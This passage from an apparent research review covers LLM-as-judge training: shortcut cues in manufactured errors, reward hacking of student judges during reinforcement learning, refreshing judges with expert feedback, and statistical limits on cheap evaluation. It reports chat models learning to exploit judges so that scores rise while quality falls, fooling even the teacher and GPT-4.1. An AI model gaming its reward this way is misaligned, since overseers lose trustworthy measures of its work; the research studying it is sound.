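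The larger model did learn something more useful, since even after the edit it was 17 to 22 points more accurate than before fine-tuning. Some of this gain may come from another shortcut. The inserted errors seem to have recognisable wording, because a simple word-counting classifier found all 311 of them when given the reasoning of only one step at a time.

A held-out test couldn't expose the shortcut because the test runs came from the same procedure as the training runs. The experiment covers one agent system and two sizes of judge, but any training set with manufactured errors carries a similar risk. The Self-Taught Evaluator and its counterpart for images both train on answers that a model deliberately made worse, and a judge might learn to recognise deliberate mistakes instead of real ones. Developers can test for this, as Xu and Gao did, by changing the suspected cue without changing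 the correct verdict.

### Student judges as rewards

Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores also rewards outputs that the judge scores highly by mistake, so it automatically finds the judge's weaknesses. When the judge's scores keep rising while real quality falls, this is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning student judges under optimisation pressure. The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 responses that the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, had scored from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning students learned to output only the score. The reasoning students first learned to reproduce the teacher's full reasoning and score, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

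Each student then served as the reward for training three chat models, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the student's expected score. At intervals, the researchers had the teacher score the chat models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The second column below gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 100 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance:

| Student judge | Agreement with the teacher | Teacher's scores for the chat models during training |
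|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 14B, score only, with the teacher's rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 4B, reasoning, never trained on the teacher's reasoning | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, never trained on the teacher's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, trained on brief teacher reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Over-optimisation, more severe than with medium reasoning |
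| 8B, trained on medium teacher reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning on average |
| 4B, trained on full teacher reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, trained on full teacher reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict how well a judge worked in training. The 14B judge that printed only a score agreed with the teacher slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only training with the reasoning judge produced chat models that the teacher rated highly at the end. The mismatch was milder for Self-J, whose higher correlation with GPT-4 did not help it pick better answers.

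Larger score-only judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. A penalty for drifting from the original chat model didn't prevent it either. In every case the judge used in training kept giving nearly perfect scores, so the collapse didn't show in its scores.

The teacher's written reasoning seems to have made the difference. Student judges that reasoned without having learned from it failed in much the same way as the score-only judges, and longer teacher reasoning gave better results than shorter reasoning. Judge size still mattered, because with a 1.7B reasoning judge, the teacher's scores for the chat models eventually declined too.

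Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the highest-scoring chat model had learned to exploit judges instead of writing better answers, which weakens the case for reasoning judges. The teacher's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because the chat models had found ways to exploit it. The researchers rewrote the teacher's instructions several times, but it still gave such outputs high scores.

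The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the exploiting model (a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with a 4B judge) to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

The reasoning students had therefore copied the teacher closely enough to share its weaknesses. The teacher's low scores reveal the failure when a chat model exploits a score-only student, but its scores rise when the chat model exploits a student that resembles the teacher. Human readers found this second kind of failure, but a developer who checks a trained model only with the teacher will miss it, and one who adds a second language model as a check may miss it too.

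### Refreshing the judge during training

A student judge learns from outputs its teacher has labelled, but reinforcement learning soon produces different ones. One remedy is to pause training, collect labels on the current outputs and update the judge. Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (May 2026). Qwen3-8B wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the student judge was another copy of the model being trained.

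Their analysis explains why the judge needs refreshing. Let A be the student's score for an output minus its average score for that prompt, and let R be the expert's score. If a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to A, the expert's average score changes by about

ΔR ≈ η · E[R · A]

where η is the size of the step and the average runs over the outputs that the model currently writes. The expert's score rises as long as the two judges' scores for the same prompt are positively correlated. Training then moves the model towards outputs on which they disagree, so the correlation falls. The formula is only approximate, and in some runs the expert's score fell while the correlation was still positive.

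They compared two ways of updating the judge. In the first, the expert writes a grading rubric for the student's prompt after reading ten graded outputs. The researchers score about 100 outputs with the expert every 50 steps, and if the expert's score has dropped, they collect new gradings and rewrite the rubric. In the second, they fine-tune the student on the expert's written gradings and repeat this at fixed intervals, whether or not over-optimisation has begun. They measured success against training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings:

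| Student judge | Stories: share of the possible gain | Experiment plans: share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, best point before over-optimisation | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric, rewritten when over-optimisation began | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer gradings | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
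| Fine-tuned on more gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped little after the first time, and for experiment plans it was no better than never updating the prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better.

Written feedback mattered here, as it did for Liu and colleagues. Ye and Benton also trained a student to predict only the expert's number, on as much data as the largest story run. After each refresh, the student agreed with the expert again, but over-optimisation returned within 200 steps. In another version, which resembled a self-teacher, the student read the expert's comments, wrote its own grading and then trained to produce that grading without the comments. It recovered about 80% of the gain whether or not it saw the expert's number, so a human expert might only need to write comments.

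These savings are relative to having an expert score every output during reinforcement learning, which would be impractical with a human expert. The expert here was a language model that also measured the final results. If the chat model had learned to exploit the expert, the exploitation would have counted as improvement, as it did with gpt-oss-120b. Each method had only one or two runs.

### How many clean labels a judge can save

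Detecting any of these failures requires clean labels, though a cheap judge's labels could perhaps replace most of them. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how far they can do so when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. The result concerns labels for measuring a model's performance, not for training a judge.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share b of a model's answers is correct. The judge marks a very large number of answers as right or wrong, and experts mark a random sample of n of them. The developer can correct the judge's bias with

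estimate = average judge mark + average of (expert mark − judge mark) on the n answers

This estimate is right on average, even with a badly biased judge. With the best weighting of the judge's marks, the n expert labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method based only on these marks can do better. They then prove that if the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but on no more than the share b, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the clean labels, however many answers it marks.

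High agreement does not guarantee even that. Take a model that is right on 90% of questions and three judges that each agree with the experts on 90% of its answers:

| The judge's mistakes | ρ² | What 1,000 clean labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects some correct answers but accepts no wrong ones | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| Half are rejected correct answers, half accepted wrong ones | 0.20 | About 1,250 |
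| Accepts every answer | 0 | 1,000 |

The last judge has learned nothing and still reaches 90% agreement, because most of the answers are correct.

The gain stayed within the limit in nearly every experiment with models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, just as using expected scores did in earlier sections. With probabilities, Llama-3.1-405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging Llama-3-70B, a somewhat weaker model, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

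A judge can save more if it judges more accurately than the model answers. If it makes a fraction f as many mistakes, the limit rises to 2/f, or eight when f is a quarter. Such an advantage is plausible when the judge only has to match an answer to a reference, but not yet when it has to compare research proposals.
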